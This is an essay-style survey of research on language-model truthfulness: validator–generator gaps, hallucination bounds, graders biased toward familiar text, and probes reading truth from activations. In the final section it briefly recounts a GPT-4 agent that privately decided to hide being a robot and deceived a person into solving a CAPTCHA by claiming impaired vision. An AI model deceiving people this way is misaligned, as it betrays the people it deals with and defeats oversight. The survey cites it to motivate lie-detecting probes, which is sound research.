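Some disagreement is reasonable. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for the name of a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply. A good judge should approve both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but a model trained on ordinary text will mostly write the more common name.

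They describe an idealized model that is uncertain which set of answers, v, is valid. Its verdict on an answer y adds up the probabilities of all the sets that contain y. To generate an answer, the model also has to choose one member of the set, with probability π(y | v):

$$P_{\text{verdict}}(y) = \sum_{v \ni y} P(v) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{answer}}(y) = \sum_{v \ni y} P(v)\,\pi(y \mid v)$$

Suppose the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the valid answers being "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and 10 percent to "stroke" being the only valid answer. When it gives one of the first two answers, it uses "heart attack" 92 percent of the time. The table also shows what it would answer if asked for a wrong answer.

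| Answer | Verdict | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.90 | 0.828 | 0.092 | 9 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 9 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.11 |

When asked whether each answer is right, the model gives "myocardial infarction" a much higher probability than "stroke", even though it is more likely to write "stroke". The model's probability of writing the heart attack answer is split between two names, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Its judgment of whether that answer is right depends on the meaning, so it is the same for both names.

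The last column removes the effect of wording. It equals the odds of the verdict, which are 0.90/0.10 = 9 for both names and 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 for "stroke". Rodriguez and colleagues prove that this holds in general, except for a factor that depends on whether people choose a wording equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. That factor is 1 in the example. The correction resembles dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral text, but it divides by the answer's probability as a deliberately wrong answer.

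Real models don't have such a tidy set of beliefs, and developers rarely train them to give wrong answers on request, so the last probability may be a poor estimate. The corrected score still worked as a training target. Rodriguez and colleagues used it to train three models on instruction following, programming and classification. Compared with the best earlier method, this raised the correlation between answers and verdicts by up to 27 points and the AUC of the answer scores by up to 7.3 points. They chose tasks on which the verdicts were already more accurate than the answers.

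That isn't true of every task or model. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that the gap between answering and checking generally widened as models became more capable, though the trend was noisy. It also found that OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at checking answers but worse at producing them, so a model that answers well won't necessarily check equally well.

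### From classification errors to false statements

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the worse a model's probabilities separate valid outputs from invalid ones, the higher its minimum rate of such errors.

They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The classification test is an equal mixture of training text and errors, with every error equally likely. A string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If c is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies

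$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ measures the model's calibration to its training text rather than to the truth. It is the difference between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

A short argument explains the inequality. Half of the test items are training text and half are errors, so 2c is the share of training text below the cut-off plus the share of errors above it. Each error above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors at a rate at least as high as their share of E.

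The share of the model's output that falls below the cut-off must be within δ of the share of training text that does. Each valid string below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these strings make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors.

Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has to state a birthday that never appeared in its training text, and it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and c is 0.5. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both 99.7 percent.

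For arbitrary facts like these, the minimum error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns agree with the predicted effect of novelty in the training text.

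The exact theorem is weaker than this rule of thumb. With N training examples, a share s of facts that appear once and 364 wrong dates per person, it guarantees

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If s is 0.20 and δ is zero, the minimum is about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for a hundred million. The theorem also assumes that each fact has only one wording and that no pattern links one person's birthday to another's.

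The most important assumption is that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, rescaling the model's probabilities above the cut-off would lower its training loss, so ordinary training should make δ small. But this holds only for base models. A program that answers from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, although its output doesn't match the training text.

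A model calibrated to text can still repeat popular misconceptions. The theorem excludes this case by assuming error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods.

The theorem's classifier also applies a cut-off to string probability instead of prompting the model for a verdict, as P(True) does, so a model could give good verdicts and still generate many errors. The theorem is compatible with the finding that models write mostly grammatical sentences even though no probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical ones well. Its test weights valid strings by how often they occur and draws errors at random, whereas grammar benchmarks give rare sentences as much weight as common ones and use errors that closely resemble correct sentences.

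### Objections and a rival explanation

The LessWrong post *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, which covers the paper's abstract and introduction, raises the possibility that this connection between generation and classification is trivial. The classifier is just a cut-off on the model's own probabilities, so the inequality relates two properties of those probabilities. It doesn't explain why a model gives falsehoods high probabilities. For birthdays, the reason is that the training text lacks the information, which was clear without the inequality. The theorem adds a numerical bound and a proof that clean training text isn't enough to prevent errors.

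The post also questions the paper's explanation of why errors survive later training. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that make guessing the best strategy by giving no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

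But the post's author points out that leading models hallucinate less as their scores rise, whereas they should hallucinate more if the usual tests reward guessing. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both from 2026, answered that they didn't know, while DeepSeek's default chat model made up a date three times in a row. DeepSeek's model also answered that it didn't know once the prompt explicitly allowed that answer. A single question is only anecdotal evidence, but the results fit the theorem's restriction to base models.

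In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) attribute confident errors to limited memory. To rule out errors caused by unseen facts, they treat every claim outside a known set of facts as false, so a model with enough memory could answer every question correctly. They prove that if memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual training loss is to be highly confident of all the facts and equally confident of some falsehoods.

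In a simple case, a model that accepts every fact and a share ε of falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. With ten bits per fact, it can reject all but about one in 1,000 falsehoods. But if there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model still accepts about as many falsehoods as facts.

The memory limit also affects a model's verdicts on whether answers are right. Guo and Li's result covers any method that accepts claims above some score, whether the score is the probability of the text or the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Changing the cut-off can make the method accept fewer falsehoods only if it also rejects more facts, or the reverse. An outside source such as a search engine can ease this limit, although *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that models may still misinterpret the facts they retrieve.

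Kalai and colleagues assume that a model is calibrated, which requires it to give some probability to facts it has never seen. Guo and Li's setting rules this out. The two explanations therefore cover different situations, and both could apply to the same model.

### Graders that prefer familiar text

Developers often use language models to grade text, and the models may give probable text better grades than it deserves. High grades for probable text aren't enough to show this bias, because fluent text is often better. In 2024, Masanari Ohi and colleagues therefore compared models' grades with people's. For several models, grades rose relative to people's as the text became more probable. The researchers reduced this bias by including strongly biased cases as examples in the prompt.

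Koki Wataoka and colleagues found a similar pattern the same year while studying why GPT-4 favours its own writing. Models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A preference for familiar text could therefore explain much of their apparent preference for their own writing.

These are mainly quality ratings by models from before 2025, so the bias may be larger or smaller when current models judge factual claims. P(True) has a related weakness, because it becomes less accurate when a statement is worded unusually.

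A grader can also rely on a familiar standard instead of a familiar text. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, decide whether requests to a chatbot were safe. These results are more recent than most others on model verdicts. Whether a request is safe has no single right answer, since a question about wine can be acceptable in one country and not in another.

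The researchers wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to know. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the F1 score, which drops when a model misses unsafe requests or flags safe ones, by 0.06 on average, or about 10 percent. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. On requests in four other languages, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the models already knew the terms.

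The models responded much less when the prompt changed the definition of safety itself, and mostly kept to the standard from their training. Alloula and colleagues compare this to updating a prior belief on new evidence. For example, if an instruction counts as 10-to-1 evidence that a request is safe, a model that starts at 2 to 1 for "unsafe" ends at 5 to 1 for "safe", but one that starts at 100 to 1 for "unsafe" ends at 10 to 1 for "unsafe".

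The experiment doesn't involve facts or grammar, and the standard was probably strong because developers train models heavily on safety. Still, a model may not apply the standard that a prompt specifies.

### Checking an answer through related questions

If a model gives the same answer every time, this may only mean that one string is much more probable than the others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. In one example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

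Xu and colleagues therefore also test what the model knows about the subject of the answer. Their score combines the share of correct answers to the original question, p₀, with the shares p₁ to p_m for m related questions:

$$\text{NCB} = p_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

NCB stands for *neighbor-consistency belief*. If a model always answers the original question correctly and gets four related questions right 100, 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, its score is about 0.77. The formula multiplies these percentages, so a single related question that the model never gets right lowers the score to zero.

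The researchers assembled 2,000 questions on science, culture, social science and sport, each with about eight related questions. Among the questions that a model always answered correctly, they compared the 35 percent with the highest NCB scores to the 35 percent with the lowest. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when other speakers in the prompt put misleading pressure on the model.

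| Model | High NCB | Low NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Answers with high scores were more stable in every model, but misleading context still often changed them. The reasoning version also declined to answer more often when the score was low, which is sensible when information conflicts. These are medium-sized open models from 2024 and 2025, so larger current models may be less easily misled.

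A model that changes its answer may still have the right belief, since it can be reasonable to defer to several people who agree. Researchers also need to know the right answers already to compute the score, so they can't use it to settle a disputed fact.

Typicality could affect this measure too. Training text contains more about famous people than about obscure ones, which should help a model answer related questions and resist false suggestions. A test can show that coherent knowledge makes an answer stable only if it compares subjects that are equally well known.

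## Reading truth from a model's internal activations

Researchers build a truth probe the same way as a grammaticality probe, but train it on true and false statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The city of Baghdad is in China".

Such a probe can also use any other difference between the two groups. For example, the true statements may be more probable or more widely believed than the false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes in 2023, and Schouten, Bloem and colleagues note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that its scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

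| What a probe might detect instead of truth | A false statement it would accept |
|---|---|
| High string probability | "The city of Paris is not in France." |
| Words that belong together | "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'." |
| Common belief | "Humans use only ten percent of their brains." |
| The answer the prompt calls for | "Paris is in Egypt", after a request for a wrong answer |

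### Probable text and negated statements

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes merely detect probable text. They used three Llama-2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also removed some obvious clues. For example, they chose each wrong country in the false city statements about as often as it appeared in the true ones, so a probe couldn't use an ending like "China" to tell whether a statement was true.

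In affirmative statements, truth and probability are hard to tell apart. Truth correlated with the largest model's log probability at 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words. Adding "not" made the correlations negative, at −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the statement false.

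We can convert these correlations into AUCs if we assume that the log probabilities of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width. String probability would then have an AUC of about 0.99 on the affirmative city statements, 0.13 on their negations and less than 0.01 on the negated Spanish statements. A probe that used only string probability would get most of the negated statements wrong.

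Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable text from improbable text. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The passages included product descriptions and programming questions, but not factual claims. These probes classified the affirmative Spanish statements accurately, but did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and probability conflict. In contrast, training a probe on city statements together with their negations made it better at classifying negated Spanish statements.

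If a probe scores true statements higher than false ones in both the affirmative and the negated sets, it can't be tracking string probability or detecting words that belong together, because either of those would rank false statements higher in the negated set.

A linear probe also couldn't work out the answer from those words and "not". The statement is true if the names belong together and there is no "not", or if they don't belong together and there is one. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of two yes-or-no signals can express this rule. The model must have combined the signals before the probe reads them.

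Another experiment by Marks and Tegmark controls for probability less well. They gave the models affirmative Spanish statements followed by "This statement is:", and shifted the activations at the end of each statement along a probe's direction. They then measured how much this changed the models' preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means a shift as large as the normal difference between true and false statements. The table shows the results for mass-mean probes.

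| Probe trained on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction for probable text also had a considerable effect, and in the 13B model it was more effective than the direction from comparing numbers. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability nearly coincide for these Spanish statements. Repeating the experiment with negated statements would be a better test, because the two directions should then have opposite effects.

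### Why probes fail on negated statements

In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's probes and a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. Neither method worked on negated versions of the same statements. According to Schouten and colleagues, both failed even when the training data included negations.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed as an explanation that the activations contain two directions. In their account, a general truth direction separates true from false for all statements, while a polarity-dependent direction does so for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes and re-examines this explanation.

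Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If g is the general direction, k the polarity-dependent one and μ an average, the activations are roughly

$$h \approx \mu + t\,g + t\,s\,k$$

The average of the true statements minus the average of the false ones is 2(g + k) for affirmative statements and 2(g − k) for negated ones. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements therefore separates the negated ones by an amount proportional to

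$$(g + k)\cdot(g - k) = \lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert k \rVert^2$$

If the general signal is stronger, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two signals are equally strong, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If the polarity-dependent signal is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Poulis and colleagues measured both signals in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more of it than the polarity-dependent one. As the equation predicts, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but it worked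 well on them starting in the middle layers.

Bürger and colleagues found their two directions by analysing only layer 12 of this model, so Poulis et al. consider the directions a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. They suggest that the early layers represent close association, as between "Beijing" and "China", and that later layers represent something more like truth.

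A probe may fail on negated statements only because the researcher chose too early a layer. High accuracy on only affirmative statements is weak evidence that a probe has found truth.

### Learning a direction without labels

Labels create another difficulty, because they record what the researchers know and not what the model has learned. Burns and colleagues' method from 2022, *contrast-consistent search*, does without them. It uses pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as a claim and its negation, and relies on the fact that their probabilities should sum to 1. If the probe gives the two statements in a pair the scores p⁺ and p⁻, training minimizes the average of

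$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the scores sum to 1, so without the second term, a probe could minimize the loss by giving every statement a score of 0.5. The second term adds 0.25 to the loss for those scores and nothing for scores of 1 and 0.

But properties other than truth can also hold for one statement in a pair and not the other. Take the claim that humans use only ten percent of their brains, and its negation. A probe for truth would score them 0 and 1, and a probe for common belief would score them 1 and 0. The method penalizes neither probe, so it does not favor truth. Even a probe that picked one statement from each pair at random would get a perfect score, if those picks could be computed from the activations.

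Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023. They also found in experiments that such methods fail when truth isn't the most *salient* feature, the one along which the activations differ most. Schouten and colleagues summarize the criticism as the concern that a probe could end up detecting what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

This fits Marks and Tegmark's results, in which contrast-consistent search in the larger models was about as accurate as methods that use labels. Their statements all follow the same few patterns and differ in little besides truth, so truth was probably the most salient feature. Ordinary text has many other features that the method could find instead.

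### Truth and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised the conceptual objection that truth is difficult to isolate from properties that accompany it, such as being widely believed or easy to verify. This applies to probes trained with labels too. Testing probes on negated statements can't solve the problem. Most people who know that Paris is in France also believe that it isn't in Japan, so a probe for common belief would pass the test.

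Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation. They used simple, uncontroversial statements so that the models would probably know the answers, but people know the answers too, so these statements can't separate what is true from what people believe. Doing that requires popular falsehoods and little-known truths, and we are least sure what the model has learned about those.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, studies how truth directions can arise in training and gives another reason for caution. It develops a proposal, also mentioned by Li and Kim, that models track truth because true statements tend to appear together in text, as do false ones. For example, a text that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely to bring up a flat Earth next.

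They trained small models on sequences with two subjects and two attributes, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Noticing that the first attribute is wrong helps a model predict the second, because it should then stop expecting the correct one. If there are very many possible attributes, this saves on average

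$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of surprisal per sequence. That is 1 bit if half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

The small saving was enough for a one-layer model to learn to encode truth. With ρ at 0.99, the model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier could not tell from its activations whether a sequence was true until after about 7,500 batches.

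Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a simplified version of the model does this. It retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the subject and compares it with the one in the text. When the two match, they partly cancel, which makes the activations smaller overall. The model then rescales all activations to a standard size, which strengthens what remains and makes its next prediction more confident.

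In this experiment, "truth" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in training. If most texts gave the wrong attribute, the model would learn the same kind of direction, but with popular errors on the "true" side. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models trained on a consistent false rule had no preference for the truth. A probe could therefore pass every test with negations and improbable text and still measure agreement with the majority of the training text.

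The evidence from real text is more limited. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked about 2 percent of the reported events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a storm did not reach the coast would count as "false". The result may therefore only show that negative statements cluster.

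Their test of Llama-3-8B is more convincing. The correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones generally made the correct word more probable again. The model therefore responds to falsehoods as the hypothesis predicts, though this doesn't show that it learned to do so in the same way as the small models.

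### Typos, inverted word order and translation

A truth signal could also depend on familiar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by rewriting statements without changing the facts they depend on. They made one to five random character edits, inserted stray punctuation, or inverted the word order like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. Separately, they negated the statements, which reverses their truth value.

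They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. They drew the material from a set of simple true and false statements and three question sets, including TruthfulQA. For each version of the statements, they measured the AUC of a linear probe, of a probe with several layers, and of P(True), the model's own verdict.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so a low AUC means that the probe couldn't separate true from false statements even after training on examples altered in the same way.

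They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to a model. To check this measure, they counted how often the statements' six-token sequences occurred in OLMo's public training text. Versions with more frequent sequences had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements with Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues summarize this decline as a slope, where a more negative number means a faster fall. The AUC of P(True) fell fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. The table shows slopes for the probe with several layers on all four datasets.

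| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models, but the slopes for Gemma-3-4B are close to zero given their margins of error. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, has the steepest slopes. This may partly be because the slope measures how much the AUC falls per unit of perplexity. If the AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.80 in two models, but perplexity rises by 100 in the first and only 25 in the second, the second model's slope is four times as steep. A large model may well predict misspelled text better, so the same typos would raise its perplexity less. P(True)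 even became slightly more robust in larger Llama models, which is also evidence against the idea that larger models' knowledge is more fragile.

The result shows that truth is harder to read from the activations when the wording is unusual. Every statement in an altered set is unusual, whether it is true or false, so the result doesn't show that probes track probability instead of truth and classify false statements as true because they are familiar.

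Perplexity doesn't explain every drop in AUC, since translation lowered the AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. The models may know fewer facts in French and Spanish, or the translation may have introduced errors. Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) but changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the activation probes. This suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probes and that the activations still separated true negated statements from false ones.

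### Shallow knowledge or harder reading

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models have shallow knowledge tied to the wording of their training text, and some of their results support this. Inverting the word order keeps nearly all the words, yet it lowered the AUC about as much as the perplexity of the inverted text would predict. The AUC also declined about as steeply on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in the usual test as on the whole set, so the decline isn't limited to facts the model hardly knew.

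But the same results could arise because the edited sentences are harder to read. Five random edits can make a city's name unreadable, and then knowing geography doesn't help. A person would also make more mistakes on such sentences, though Haller and colleagues didn't test people. The faster decline of P(True) fits this explanation too, since the model has to read the damaged sentence and answer a question about it.

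The choice of layer may add to the problem. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered versions. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers when a task takes more processing. If a misspelled sentence also takes more layers to process, a probe at the original layer may read the activations before the model has finished processing the sentence.

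Familiar topics were not more robust either. The AUC fell sharply for questions on US history, which had low perplexity, and fell less for questions on electrical engineering, which had higher perplexity. If knowledge depended only on how closely a statement resembles the training text, we would expect the opposite.

To distinguish the explanations, researchers could have the model write out the corrected sentence first. If it restored "Pairs" to "Paris" but the probe still couldn't separate the damaged true and false statements, the problem would be in connecting the sentence to the fact. If it couldn't restore the sentence, the low AUC would be little evidence of whether it had learned the fact. Unusual paraphrases without errors would be an even better test, but Haller and colleagues note that they are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

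### Where truth directions stop working

Probing has limits besides unusual wording. Poulis and colleagues kept the wording ordinary and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their factual tasks range from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list are in Germany, and their arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations. They probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

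Probes for simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B were nearly perfect from early or middle layers on. For arithmetic and for counting cities in longer lists, truth became readable in much later layers. Probes trained on simple facts worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but not on counting in longer lists.

The model's inability to count doesn't fully explain this. A probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUC of 0.82 on new five-city lists, while a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on those same lists. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but in a direction that the two-city probe didn't use.

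The longer statements also differ in length and form, so Poulis and colleagues can't attribute the whole effect to difficulty. Their results still make a universal truth direction less likely, at least in models of this size. Poulis and colleagues mention a proposal by Ying and colleagues (2026) that models have truth directions of varying generality, with limits that depend on whether a statement is empirical, logical or fictional. That would fit a direction that works for many simple facts but not for arithmetic.

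Most probes also assume that every statement is either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements that are neither, as far as a model can know. These statements use invented names that exist neither in the world nor in fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

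A standard probe can only place such a statement somewhere between true and false. To let it abstain, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used *conformal prediction*, which gives each statement a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set includes the right one with a guaranteed frequency. They counted the probe as abstaining if the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither. The standard probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false, so a confident score doesn't prove that the model knows anything about the subject.

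Their method trains separate probes for true, false and neither. It also uses the activations at every token, because a statement like "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value before the last word. The method classified statements more accurately than the standard probes did, including on topics it wasn't trained on.

However, typicality could be influencing the third category. An invented name is a string the model has hardly seen, so a probe for "neither" might just detect unfamiliar names. Real cities that the model has probably never encountered would be a better test, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves suggest using more natural examples.

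They also report that the directions for true and false aren't exact opposites, and conclude that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. But adding a third category can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1), so that the true and false averages are exact opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each gives a direction of (1.5, −0.5) for true statements and (−1.5, −0.5) for false ones. The cosine between these directions is −0.8, while exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. The published directions come from a more complex method, but it also separates each group from the other two.

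### The judgement and the reply

A model can judge a statement correctly and still write something else. Marks and Tegmark mention a GPT-4 agent that wrote in its private notes that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot, then persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. A probe would be especially useful in such cases, but only if it detects the model's judgement and not the reply the model is about to give.

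The position where researchers read the activations therefore matters. In prompts that end with "This statement is:", Marks and Tegmark found that the activations at the last position directly encode the next word, "TRUE" or "FALSE". A probe at that position could be highly accurate without providing any information beyond the model's reply. They avoided this problem by reading the activations at the end of the statement itself, with no question in the prompt.

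When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts, the truth direction their probes found was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question led to similar directions, even though some asked for "True" or "False" and others for "Yes" or "No". So the probes probably weren't detecting one particular word, but they could still have been detecting whether the model was about to answer positively.

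In all of these prompts, a true statement calls for a positive answer. If the prompt instead asked "Is the following wrong?", the right reply to a true statement would be "No". A probe for truth should then give the same outputs as before, while a probe for the prescribed answer should give the opposite ones. Asking for a wrong answer would also separate truth from the prescribed answer, but Marks and Tegmark explicitly set such cases aside.

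Some evidence suggests that a model's judgement and its reply differ in practice. A 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others, which Poulis and colleagues cite, described three kinds of disagreement between probes and a model's output. The probes were often better calibrated when the output was uncertain.

Earlier sentences in the prompt also affect a probe's output, and often they should. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. They placed relevant facts before a proposed answer, for example that December is in New York's winter. They used a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on questions without added facts. The probe's average score for an answer rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when the facts supported it and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

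But strings of random characters changed the probes' scores about as much as the relevant facts did. When Schouten and colleagues included the facts in the training data, the effect of random characters fell to about half that of the facts. A change in a probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its judgement, unless irrelevant text of the same length leaves the score unchanged.

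The model seems to use the direction during inference from stated facts. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of those facts toward "false". This lowered the scores of answers that followed from the facts by up to about ten percentage points and raised the scores of answers that contradicted them. Of two versions of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned one responded more strongly in its later layers to whether the prompt called a fact correct or incorrect. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to treat what a prompt asserts as true, even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

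## Wording prompts to ask for correctness and typicality separately

Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes correct text from typical text by asking it about each property separately. For a sentence, the prompts could be "Is this grammatical?" and "How common are sentences like this?" For a fact, they could be "What is the answer?" and "What would most people say?" If the model separates the two properties, it should call a popular misconception false and say that many people believe it.

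Even when a model replies differently to the two questions, typicality could still influence its answer about correctness. Researchers need a crossed design to measure that influence.

### Measuring the influence of each property

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions about equal numbers of items of each kind. The table shows invented percentages of "yes" replies.

| Items | "Is this correct?" | "Is this common?" |
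|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 95 | 92 |
| Rare and correct | 70 | 28 |
| Common and wrong | 45 | 70 |
| Rare and wrong | 15 | 10 |

On average, the model labels 82.5 percent of the correct items and 30 percent of the wrong ones as correct, so correctness raises that rate by 52.5 percentage points. It also labels 70 percent of the common items as correct but only 42.5 percent of the rare ones, so frequency raises the rate by 27.5 points. If the labels reflected only correctness, frequency would have no effect.

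Replies to the question about frequency should show the opposite pattern, depending on frequency and not on correctness. Frequency changes the reply by 62 points, but correctness also changes it by 20. If the wording had no effect, both columns would be the same. The wording does affect this model's replies, but each property also affects the reply to the question about the other.

Correctness changes the verdict by 52.5 points and frequency by 27.5, a difference of 25 points. This difference always equals the approval rate for rare correct items minus the rate for common wrong ones, here 70 − 45. If frequency had the larger effect, the model would approve common wrong items more often than rare correct ones.

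A yes-bias that adds the same number of points to every cell cancels out of both effects. But percentages can't exceed 100, so a strong bias would shrink the differences between cells near that limit. Finer comparisons also depend on the scale. Frequency affects the verdict more for wrong items than for correct ones in percentage points (30 versus 25), but less in log-odds (1.53 versus 2.10).

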